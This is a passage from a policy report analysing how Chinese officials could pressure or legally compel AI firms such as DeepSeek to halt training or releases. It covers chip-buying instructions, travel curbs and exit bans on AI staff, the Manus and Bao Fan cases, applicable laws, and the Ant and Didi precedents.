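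Small quantities of H200s have also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile. By the end of October, a server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. The high price suggests that the restrictions were making chips scarce, but also that some buyers were willing to pay heavily to get around them. It is unclear who those buyers were, or whether any had received instructions not to buy.

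The case that fits this pattern least well is from October 2026. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a new Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Kwon reports that it performs similarly to the RTX Pro 6000D, which the CAC had told companies to stop buying a year earlier. The companies planned to use the new card mainly for inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions), even though officials had reportedly wanted them in July to use Chinese chips first for inference.

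Officials may have quietly approved the orders, or the companies may have decided they needed the computing power more than they feared the regulators. The companies may also have ordered more than they expect to get. Nvidia told some customers it could supply only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, and buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. Nvidia planned to send the first samples in December and begin commercial shipments in early 2027, so customs had not yet had to decide whether to let the cards in.

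Tansun Technology, a smaller company listed in Shenzhen, announced on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards. It warned shareholders that short supply or foreign technology rules could delay or reduce the delivery. Outsiders cannot easily tell when an unwritten instruction has ended. But a listed company would be unlikely to publish an order that it thought its own government had forbidden, so the instruction of September 2025 probably did not cover the new card, or companies believed that it no longer applied.

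Five instructions are too few to separate the possible causes. Between 2024 and 2026, officials became firmer and began using customs to enforce their instructions, while Chinese chips improved and Beijing grew warier of relying on American technology. Any of these changes could have reduced purchases. What companies stood to lose by complying also varied. They gave up the RTX Pro 6000D easily when they thought it overpriced, then ordered a similar card in huge numbers once computing power was scarce. There is good evidence that AI companies comply when they lose little by it or when customs leaves them no choice, but much less evidence that they will give up something valuable just because an official asks.

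### Instructions about the models themselves

Officials also encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's after the success of its R1 model in January 2025, the Financial Times reported that August. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei chips but had persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei for inference, and the release was delayed.

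On this account, DeepSeek seriously tried to follow the guidance and gave up when that did not work. It is not known to have been penalized. By July 2026 officials were allowing H200s for training while asking companies to use Chinese chips for inference, much the same division DeepSeek had already adopted. The guidance contributed to a delayed release, which officials did not intend. They wanted DeepSeek to succeed with Chinese chips, so the episode is a poor guide to what would happen if they wanted it to stop.

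The evidence on foreign funding is more ambiguous. When DeepSeek sought outside investors in 2026, it excluded foreigners. Regulators may have told it to do so, but Liang could also have made the decision himself, either because foreign shareholders might have complicated a later listing in Shanghai or because he expected officials to object.

It is unclear whether regulators have given AI companies unwritten instructions about when to release a model or whether to publish its weights, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. The chip instructions became public because many people knew about them, including managers at several companies, server suppliers and customs agents, and because Nvidia has to report its sales. An instruction to delay one model might involve only an official and a founder, and to outsiders it would look like an ordinary engineering delay. Informal advice to AI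 staff to avoid foreign travel is more likely to come out because it affects more people.

A regulator can easily check whether a model has been released. If the CAC told a laboratory not to publish a particular model, it would know within hours if the laboratory had disobeyed. For open weights, however, the instruction would have to arrive before publication.

Training is harder to check. Customs can stop a shipment of chips, and a shortage could delay a laboratory's next large model. But customs has no control over chips already in a data centre, and a laboratory told to stop a training run could move the work to another site.

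## Pressure on founders and staff

A founder can order the company to act, whereas a state director with a veto can only block decisions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls about 92% of the votes. If officials persuaded him to end a training run, no other shareholder could reverse the decision, and the engineers would be following an ordinary instruction from their employer.

Personal pressure, such as taking a founder's passport, is harder for a company to absorb than a fine, which it can pay out of its profits. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek's managers told potential investors it would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercialisation, so money may matter less than usual there. At Zhipu, where eight shareholders run the company together, officials might have to persuade several people.

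### Invitations and regulatory talks

Officials often honour founders before putting pressure on them. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, and attended a symposium on private enterprise with Xi Jinping on 17 February. The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025) includes a photograph of news footage of the symposium. Liang was invited to meet Li before R1 made DeepSeek famous, which fits the Jamestown Foundation's view that the invitation was one of a series of official recognitions going back to 2020.

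There is no evidence that either leader gave Liang an instruction. But a founder who has appeared with Xi gains some protection from lesser officials and has more to lose by falling out with the leadership. Jack Ma, who had been out of favour since Ant's share offering was halted, also attended the February symposium.

DeepSeek may have turned down an invitation from a provincial leader. On 13 February 2025 Wang Hao, the Party secretary of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, held a technology symposium with local companies including Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree, but DeepSeek did not attend. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) argues that the province must have invited the company and that DeepSeek probably declined, perhaps because local officials could not give it the computing power it needed. This is a consultancy's conjecture, which neither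 side has confirmed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that month, so he may simply avoid public events. If Trivium is right, a founder can turn down a provincial leader without any visible penalty, but Liang might respond differently to a summons from Beijing.

In 2015, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules for its regulatory talks with online news providers. The agency must give the reason in advance, send at least two officials and keep a record. A company that does not correct its conduct after the talk can be fined, suspended or stripped of its licence. The talk may have a legal basis, but it usually ends in a promise from the company, so there is no decision to appeal.

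Founders under pressure sometimes promise more than the regulator publicly demanded. In April 2018 the media regulator ordered ByteDance to permanently close Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app. Within a day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology for failing to promote the right values and promised to increase the company's content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The app did not return. This is good evidence that pressure can make a founder withdraw a running service and change how the rest of the company works, but it comes from a case where the order was public and anyone could see whether the app was still available.

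### Travel advice, passports and permits

Since early 2025 officials have tried to stop leading AI staff from taking their knowledge abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that authorities were telling AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Taipei Times (2025), executives were also told to avoid American allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met.

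The Decoder, a technology news site, describes travel guidance from authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, who feared that staff might leak secrets, emigrate or be arrested abroad and used as bargaining chips. The guidance was not a formal ban, but one founder of a large AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States after receiving instructions from Beijing. That is a clearer case of compliance than Liang's absence from Paris, because nobody has established why Liang was absent.

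In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, was holding the passports of important research staff. NDTV's account of the report also describes government involvement in deciding which investors could approach DeepSeek. It is unclear how many people lost their passports, though DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time. It is also unclear whether High-Flyer acted on its own initiative or on official instructions. A company worried about rivals hiring its engineers might well take their passports without state prompting.

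According to a Bloomberg report of 26 May 2026, reprinted in The Edge Singapore as *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, government agencies had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, so a junior researcher with rare skills might need approval when a more senior manager did not.

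The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites the same Bloomberg report but describes researchers at several firms surrendering their passports. The reprinted Bloomberg text mentions that state-owned enterprises hold passports, but describes only an approval requirement for AI staff. The Next Web also dates the DeepSeek case to 2026, a year too late. Its claim that several firms collected passports is therefore doubtful, but there is no similar reason to doubt the approval requirement.

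In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the travel approval requirement now covered some spouses and children, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary, adds that this was not a blanket ban and that officials planned to add more people over time. Requiring approval for families may be meant to keep staff from emigrating, since researchers who travel abroad have more reason to return if their families are still in China.

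| First report | Who was affected | Restriction | Legal basis named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, February 2025 | AI founders and researchers | Avoid the United States and its allies; report trips | None |
| The Information, March 2025 | Research staff at DeepSeek | Parent company holds passports | None |
| Financial Times, March 2026 | Two founders of Manus | Ban on leaving China | Review under foreign investment rules; no exit law named |
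| Bloomberg, May 2026 | Selected staff at private AI firms | Approval before travel | None |
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | Some of their spouses and children | Approval before travel | None |

All five reports rely on unnamed sources. They describe the same direction of policy, with firmer controls in the later reports, but no agency has published a list of the people affected or the criteria for approval.

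### Exit bans

An exit ban is an official decision that border officers enforce. An employer's custody of a passport is legally different, as Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, explain. China's Passport Law forbids holding another person's passport unlawfully, so an engineer might have grounds to demand their passport back from a private employer. Few would want to try, and those who succeeded could still face an exit ban.

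Chinese law has long let State Council departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they may endanger national security or interests. A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 adds citizens who violate rules on export control or technology transfer in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security (Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Article 4 sets no time limit on these bans. Article 6 requires the authority to give the person the facts, reasons, legal basis and means of redress in writing, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

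An exit ban with such a notice would come close to formal legal process, but officials could invoke the exception in almost any case involving an advanced AI model. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that the terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". The CAC responded to public worries by saying that the rules were not aimed at ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

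The approvals that AI staff now need must have a legal basis other than the new regulation, or none at all. Song and Guan point out that the regulation does not create a general approval system, and that officials cannot restrict people just because of their job or employer. The new ground for restrictions requires a violation, and nobody has accused the researchers' children of one.

Officials can more easily justify an exit ban once an investigation has begun. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely bars people who may face investigation from leaving the country. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) says Gizmodo reported on 23 September 2026 that the CAC was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed users' queries to the American model Claude. Nothing connects that check to an exit ban, but it might give officials a reason for one.

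### The founders of Manus

Manus, which makes an AI agent, shows how an exit ban works alongside a formal decision. The company began in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and would close Manus's operations in China. Chinese authorities opened a review, noting that Manus still depended on Chinese staff and technology.

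In March 2026 the NDRC summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, the Financial Times reported on 25 March (Bloomberg Government, *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026). They could still travel within the country (The Standard, *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*). Officials gave the review of the Meta deal as the reason, but are not reported to have cited a law on exit bans.

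The NDRC blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes a one-line statement that named the office responsible for security reviews of foreign investment but gave no reasons, citing only "laws and regulations" in general. China's Foreign Investment Law makes the result of such a review final, so the order left no way to challenge it.

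Undoing the sale was complicated because Meta had already begun to absorb Manus's roughly 100 staff and its software, according to eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition*. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was independent again in September under its original founding team.

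It is hard to tell how much the exit ban contributed. Keeping Xiao and Ji in China let officials question them again and ensure that they did not keep working for Meta abroad. But Meta had its own reasons to comply, including its large advertising sales to Chinese companies, and the formal order might have been enough by itself. The case is better evidence that officials can reach founders who have moved abroad, since both men came to Beijing when summoned. Officials wanted to prevent American ownership of Manus, though, and the company kept developing its product.

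### Bao Fan and the loss of a founder

Detention for investigation removes a founder from the company. China's anti-corruption bodies can hold suspects for months without charge or access to a lawyer under a power called *liuzhi*. The Supervision Law authorizes this, but outsiders may learn little about where a detainee is or why they are being held.

Bao Fan was the founder, chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder of China Renaissance, an investment bank that had arranged many of China's biggest technology deals. On 16 February 2023 the bank told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it could not contact him. Its shares fell by as much as half the next day before recovering some of the loss. On 26 February the bank said Bao was cooperating with an investigation by "certain authorities".

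The bank stayed open under other managers, but Bao's absence prevented its auditors from finishing their work on the 2022 accounts, so trading in its shares stopped in April 2023. When trading resumed in September 2024, the price fell by more than half in a day. Bao had resigned in February 2024, officially for health and family reasons, and a co-founder became chairman. News reports in August 2025 said the authorities had released him.

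Investigators had reportedly detained another senior banker from China Renaissance before Bao, and nothing suggests that they wanted to close the bank. His case is therefore poor evidence of what officials can achieve by detaining a founder to change a company's decisions. It does show that a company can suffer when its founder is detained, because China Renaissance lost access to the stock market and much of its value, though its staff kept working.

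A founder's detention might disrupt daily work less at an AI laboratory than at a firm that arranges mergers, because training a model depends less on the founder's personal contacts. If Liang were detained, DeepSeek's engineers could continue a training run that already had chips, electricity and a budget. The greater damage would be to shareholder decisions, because shareholders could pass nothing without Liang or someone authorised to vote for him. His detention would also probably delay the Shanghai listing that DeepSeek is reportedly planning.

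Officials who want to stop such a run would therefore gain more by threatening Liang than by detaining him. A frightened founder who is still in charge can call the head of engineering. Once he is in custody, officials have to find someone else whom the staff will obey, or get him to send instructions.

### What stays behind and who leaves

Founders can halt work quickly, but their researchers would still know how to do it. If Liang closed DeepSeek, its code and model weights would still exist on its servers, and its staff could join Alibaba or ByteDance. Travel controls would make it harder for the staff to regroup in California but would not stop them from doing so in Hangzhou. Officials who wanted to end a line of research would therefore have to put pressure on every laboratory that might hire these researchers.

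Staff at the laboratory could also resist quietly. A founder under pressure might publicly order a halt but let a small team continue. Officials could also press individual engineers, but the number of people involved would grow quickly. The Next Web expects the travel controls to become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

The same controls may push away the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg warned that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as arguing that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

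These are predictions, and there are no figures yet on whether more researchers have left because of the controls. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This suggests America has become less attractive or harder to enter, in which case the controls would do Beijing less harm. But most of that period came before the controls, and the figure isn't limited to Chinese researchers.

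The people most likely to leave are probably students and junior researchers who are not yet important enough to need a permit. Established founders are much easier to call back, as Xiao and Ji found, because they have companies, colleagues and often families in China. Officials have far less leverage over a graduate student who takes a job abroad before joining a Chinese laboratory.

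## Legal powers behind an informal request, and the cases of Ant and Didi

The force of an informal request depends on which formal orders officials could issue, and on whether the founder who receives it believes they would issue them. Liang could ignore an agency's request to end a DeepSeek training run if the agency had no means of enforcing it. But if the agency could suspend DeepSeek's chatbot the next morning, he would probably comply without a formal order.

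### Which powers reach a model in training

Chinese law gives officials many ways to suspend an internet service but far fewer to stop the work done before a service launches. The table lists the main powers and the kinds of halt they could support.

| Law or rules | Main articles | Halt it could support | Does it reach a model in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | 17, 21 | Holding back a release; withdrawing a service | Not directly |
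| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | 58, 64, 69 | Withdrawing a service; closing the lab | Only as a network security risk |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | 24, 44, 45 | Any of the four | Yes, if officials object to the handling of data |
| National Security Law, 2015 | 59, 79 | None without another law | In principle, but it sets no penalties |
| Emergency Response Law, 2024 | 73, 74 | Stopping a training run; withdrawing a service | Yes, once an emergency has begun |

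The generative AI measures mostly regulate services. Under Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The April 2023 draft had required an assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The CAC can hold back a release by not completing a filing, and the company then has no decision to contest.

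Under Article 21, officials first apply the penalties in other laws to a service that is already running. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the fines and the power to terminate a service that were in the draft.

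Even the power to suspend may lack a legal basis. Seven agencies issued the measures as departmental rules. Where no higher law covers the conduct, Article 13 of the Administrative Punishment Law lets such rules create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A company could argue that the agencies had no right to create suspension as a penalty, and officials could reply that suspension is a corrective step, not a penalty. But a company that needs the CAC to accept its next filing has little reason to raise the issue in court.

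Companies may also suspend a service before anyone orders them to. After China introduced new compliance rules, some major platforms switched off their human-like role-play agents pending further review, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Article 2 exempts AI not offered to the public, but it is unclear whether this covers a new model at a laboratory that already runs a chatbot. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and Article 19 requires them to explain their training data to inspectors. DeepSeek is a provider, so officials could argue that both articles apply to its next model. DeepSeek could answer that the exemption applies to each model separately. Even if officials won that argument, Article 21 would let them suspend only "the related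 services", which do not include a training run.

The Cybersecurity Law, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), carries heavier penalties. Article 69 lets officials suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke the operating licence of a company that fails to remove banned content, if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Article 64 allows the same penalties against a company that does not check its users' real identities.

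A model in training has no users and publishes nothing, so neither article fits it. The general duty to protect a network from attacks and leaks fits a training cluster better, but Article 61 sets fines of up to 10 million yuan for breaching that duty and does not mention suspension.

Article 58 also lets provincial or central departments summon the head of a company to a regulatory talk when a network it operates poses fairly large security risks. The company must then remove the danger as they require. The law defines a network broadly enough to include a data centre, so officials could demand changes to a training run if they could present the risk as one of cybersecurity, though none of the law's penalty clauses mentions Article 58.

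Officials could also stop a training run by restricting the chips it uses. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as telecoms and energy networks, must submit purchases that may affect national security for review. Under Article 67, officials can order an operator to stop using equipment that has failed or skipped the review. Such an order would stop training at a data centre that relied on that equipment, but only if officials had classed the data centre as critical infrastructure. It is not known whether any AI laboratory's data centre has that status.

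In ordinary times, the Data Security Law of 2021 comes closest to covering AI training. Article 3 defines data handling to include using and processing data, which a laboratory does throughout a training run. Article 44 lets an agency hold a regulatory talk with a company about risky data handling and demand changes. Article 45 lets the agency suspend a company's business or revoke its licence if the company neglects its duty to protect data and either refuses to correct the problem or causes serious harm, such as a large leak.

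These powers are better suited to a halt over a model's training data than to one over what the model might be able to do. Officials who feared a model's abilities would first have to find fault with its data. That might not be difficult, because laboratories train large models on far more text than anyone could check by hand.

Article 24 of the same law also provides for national security reviews of data handling, whose decisions are final. The CAC's review measures, as revised in 2022, let its review office open a case against an online platform with the approval of the Party's cyberspace commission. Article 16 of those measures requires the company to take the precautions reviewers ask for during the review. An instruction to pause training would fit that wording if a laboratory with a public chatbot counts as an online platform, as it probably does. Officials would not have to prove a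 violation first, so this looks like the easiest formal way to stop a training run when there is no emergency.

The National Security Law of 2015 has the broadest wording. Article 59 provides for reviews of key technologies and other activities that may affect national security, and Article 79 obliges companies to cooperate with security measures that departments request. Either article could apply to a model in training. The law contains no penalties, so an agency that wanted to fine or suspend a laboratory would need another statute, but a manager asked to cooperate under Article 79 may comply without checking whether the law has penalties.

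The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, allows the most direct physical measures. After a natural disaster, an accident or a public health emergency, Article 73 lets the government in charge restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activity that could make the harm worse. After an incident that threatens public order, Article 74 lets it control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a particular area, so it could stop a training run without management's agreement by cutting the power.

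The law is much less useful as a precaution. Article 2 defines an emergency as something that has happened suddenly and causes or could cause serious social harm. A model already disabling hospital computers would probably qualify, but one that officials only expected to be dangerous probably would not. The law allows some measures when an emergency is about to happen, but at that stage it permits closing only places exposed to the danger, not the data centre causing it.

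Article 10 also requires measures to be proportionate to the danger, and Article 86 requires the government to lift them once the danger is under control. The emergency powers would therefore support a pause better than a permanent closure. An amending decision of 6 November 2026 changed a clause on planning but did not change these powers.

Only one recent set of rules deals mainly with AI research itself, the trial measures on ethics review that the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued in April 2026. The measures rely mainly on institutions to review their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A laboratory's committee could reject a project before training began, but the laboratory would normally have chosen the committee.

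### Draft export controls and a missing AI law

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries' notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of these technologies in advance, including transfers already under way.

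The events they must register include a change that puts the owner of a Chinese technology under foreign control, much like Meta's purchase of Manus. If the rule had existed in 2025, officials might have learned of a similar deal before it closed.

The draft also covers biomedicine and solar power. Across the three fields, it would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26. The banned technologies include AI that writes and alters malicious code, and the restricted ones include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

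These controls apply when technology leaves China, so they do not cover training inside the country. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to serve foreign users through a website, an app or a programming interface.

Open weights are a harder case. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences, granted more or less on application, for new open-source releases. This would be a small obstacle, but a company would presumably have to apply before publishing, which would warn officials of the release. It is unclear what would happen if the model contained a banned technology, since the ministry could hardly license that automatically.

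Reuters reported in July 2026 that, before the draft, authorities had talked informally with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) about possibly restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, even unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions that report alongside the published proposals, which would not restrict online access. The companies may have talked officials out of the wider restriction, or officials may have raised it only to hear the reaction. Officials could also still impose it informally.

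China has no general AI law. In October 2025, Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* described the plan for a comprehensive law as stalled. The new clause, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, promises support for AI research and stronger safety supervision but gives no agency the power to stop anything. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that the national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft had appeared.

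Work on a basic, comprehensive AI law now seems to have resumed. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, said the government would speed it up, Caixin reported. Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training, but until a draft appears nobody can tell whether an agency could stop a training run that failed to meet them.

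### Ant, October and November 2020

Ant runs the payment app Alipay. By 2020 it had also built a huge consumer lending business in which banks supplied most of the money and carried most of the risk. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November and raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history.

On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality because they lent only against collateral. He compared the international rules on bank capital to a club for old people. Two days later Ant set a share price that valued it at more than $300 billion. Over the rest of the week, small investors bid for far more shares than were on sale.

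On 31 October a State Council committee on financial stability, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, called for financial technology to come fully under regulation. On 2 November the central bank, the banking and securities regulators and the foreign exchange agency summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives to a regulatory talk, which the agencies announced in a single sentence. The same day regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of loans made jointly with banks, compared with the roughly 2% Ant had been funding.

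Ant promised to act on the regulators' views but did not withdraw its offering. On the evening of 3 November, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing there. Ant itself then suspended the Hong Kong half of the offering, and investors got their money back.

The exchange acted under Article 26 of the securities regulator's rules on registering new listings and Article 60 of the exchange's own review rules. Together these allow it to suspend a listing when a major event means that a company may no longer meet the listing conditions. It named two such events, the change in the regulatory environment and the regulatory talk, an informal meeting that officials had held the day before. Any regulator that can hold such a meeting can supply a reason of this kind for a formal decision.

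The suspension came close to formal legal process, since the exchange issued a written decision that cited specific rules and gave brief reasons. Ant may have been able to challenge it in court, because the Supreme People's Court has allowed lawsuits against stock exchanges over their regulatory decisions since 2005. But a lawsuit could not have saved a listing due in two days, and the draft lending rules had already made the offer price look far too high.

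The Wall Street Journal reported later that month, citing unnamed officials, that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale. If so, the exchange was carrying out his decision. Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that regulators had worried about Ant's lending for years and acted before the public bought the shares. Officials could hardly have written the lending rules from scratch in nine days, but the speech may explain why they published them three days before the listing.

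After the suspension, the agencies achieved a great deal through talks alone. They summoned Ant again in December 2020 and April 2021, and it agreed to reorganise itself as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators ended the main part of the case that July with fines of about 7.1 billion yuan. Alipay continued to operate throughout this period.

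### Didi, June 2021 to July 2022

Didi published its plan for a New York listing on 10 June 2021. In the weeks before it listed, the CAC suggested that Didi delay the listing and first examine its network security, according to a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed people. Didi's investors had waited years for a chance to sell, and no agency had forbidden the listing. Didi went ahead on 30 June and raised $4.4 billion.

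On Friday 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi and told it to stop registering new users. On Sunday 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app for illegally collecting personal information. When American markets reopened on 6 July after a holiday, Didi's shares fell by about a fifth. The CAC ordered the removal of 25 more of Didi's apps on 9 July, and on 16 July officials from seven agencies, including the police and state security ministries, moved into Didi's offices.

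Didi later said it had not known before the listing that the CAC would open a review or stop new registrations. This is consistent with the Journal's report, because Didi could have received a suggestion to wait without learning what would happen if it refused.

The legal basis for the review was weak. The review measures then in force covered purchases by operators of critical information infrastructure, and the CAC did not publicly identify Didi as such an operator or say which purchase was at issue. On 10 July, after it had opened the review, the CAC published a draft that would extend the measures to data handling and to foreign listings by companies with data on more than a million users.

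In late November Bloomberg reported that regulators had asked Didi's executives for a plan to leave the New York exchange. Didi announced on 3 December that it would leave, and its shareholders approved the move in May 2022, although no agency published an order.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, and its chairman and president 1 million yuan each. It based the fine partly on the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, neither of which was in force when the review began. The CAC explained that the violations had gone on for seven years and had not stopped. Didi publicly accepted the decision but could not register new users again until January 2023.

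Passengers who already had the app could book rides throughout those eighteen months. The CAC had cut Didi off from new customers, which reduced its market share, but it never shut down the service.

### What needed a formal act

| | Ant | Didi |
|---|---|---|
| Informal step | Regulatory talk, 2 November 2020 | Suggestion to delay the listing, June 2021 |
| Immediate result | Ant promised to comply but kept its offering open | Didi listed anyway |
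| First formal act | Suspension of the listing, one day after the talk | Security review, two days after the listing |
| What stopped | The share sale | New registrations and downloads |
| What continued | Payments and lending | Rides for existing users |
| Possible challenge | Lawsuit against the exchange | Request to the CAC to reconsider, or perhaps a lawsuit |

The informal step did not stop the listing in either case. Didi is better evidence that an informal request can fail, because the company had weeks to comply and chose not to. Ant had only a day, and it is unclear whether the regulators asked it to withdraw its offering or had already decided to have the exchange stop it.

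Didi received two informal requests within about six months. It ignored the first but followed the second, which was to delist from New York. In between, the CAC had opened a review, removed Didi's apps and put officials in its offices, which made a threat of something worse easy to believe. The two requests aren't fully comparable, because by November the shares had fallen well below the offer price and a New York listing was worth less to Didi than it had been in June. But leaving was still expensive, and Didi did so without a published order.

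Other companies drew the same conclusion. LinkDoc, a medical data company, shelved its New York listing within days of the action against Didi. Formal action against one company can therefore make informal requests to others more effective for some time.

The two cases also show that formal action can be fast. The exchange suspended Ant's listing a day after the talk, and the CAC opened its review of Didi two days after the company listed. Officials can produce a formal decision almost overnight if they are willing to give thin reasons and settle the details later, so deniability is probably a stronger reason than speed for asking informally.

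Neither company was in a good position to challenge what happened. Didi could have asked the CAC to reconsider its own decision or gone straight to court, but a court probably would not have accepted a case against the agency. Both companies also needed the goodwill of the same regulators for years afterwards, so even a clear right to sue would have been of little use to them.

The Ant and Didi cases cannot show how often informal requests succeed, because failed requests are more likely to become public than successful ones. If Didi had quietly postponed its listing in June 2021, outsiders would probably have attributed the delay to market conditions.

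In both cases officials also worked through a gatekeeper outside the company: the stock exchange for Ant, and the app stores for Didi. If an AI laboratory rents its computers, the company that supplies them is such a gatekeeper, even for training runs.

### Zhang's cycle of laxity and crackdown

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang sees both cases as part of a wider pattern. In *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its technology companies, she describes a pyramid with the top leaders above the agencies and the agencies above the companies. The leaders set the direction but get little reliable information about what happens below them.

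While the leaders want growth, an agency that confronts a powerful company risks acting against their wishes, so agencies hold back and problems build up. When a scandal or a crisis then alarms the leaders, they signal a change. Agencies rush to show they have understood, each using whatever powers it has, and the courts do little to restrain them. Share prices and investment fall until the leaders call for calm, and the agencies retreat.

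Much of what happened to Ant and Didi fits this account. Regulators had let Ant's lending grow for years before four agencies summoned its leaders nine days after Ma's speech. Seven agencies entered Didi's offices. In March 2022, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, Liu He called on officials to finish the clean-up of the big platforms quickly and to make regulation more predictable. The CAC fined Didi four months later and then let it return to normal business.

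The account also helps explain why a founder might take a request more seriously at some times than at others. In a lax period, a founder may reasonably doubt that a refusal will have consequences. During a crackdown, the same request from the same official is much more threatening, although the law has not changed. In a later article on AI, Zhang argues that Chinese regulation is more lenient than it looks because the state wants the industry to grow. She warns that rules that lag behind the technology could lead to serious accidents. If she is right, AI companies' present freedom is poor evidence of how officials would treat them after such an accident.

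Zhang's cycle explains why agencies suddenly become zealous better than it explains how companies respond. Didi's decision, for example, does not fit it well. The crackdown was well under way by June 2021, and regulators had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan that April. Didi had good reason to take the CAC seriously, but it still went ahead with its listing.

More generally, the account is hard to test. Almost any crackdown follows some alarming event, and without a definition of a crisis fixed in advance, the theory can explain each swing only after it has happened. Recent AI policy also doesn't look much like a single swing. In 2026 officials tightened control over researchers' travel and technology exports, while allowing companies some H200 chips and promising open-source developers automatic licences.

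Zhang could answer that each field has its own cycle and that AI has not yet had its crisis. That is a fair reply, but it means her account can't be tested on AI until a crisis comes. A serious accident with a Chinese model while the economy was weak would help test her account against the Carnegie Endowment's. Several agencies would likely act within days if Zhang is right, whereas the response would likely be milder if the Carnegie Endowment is right that leaders loosen control when growth is poor.

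## Whether an informal order could stop DeepSeek

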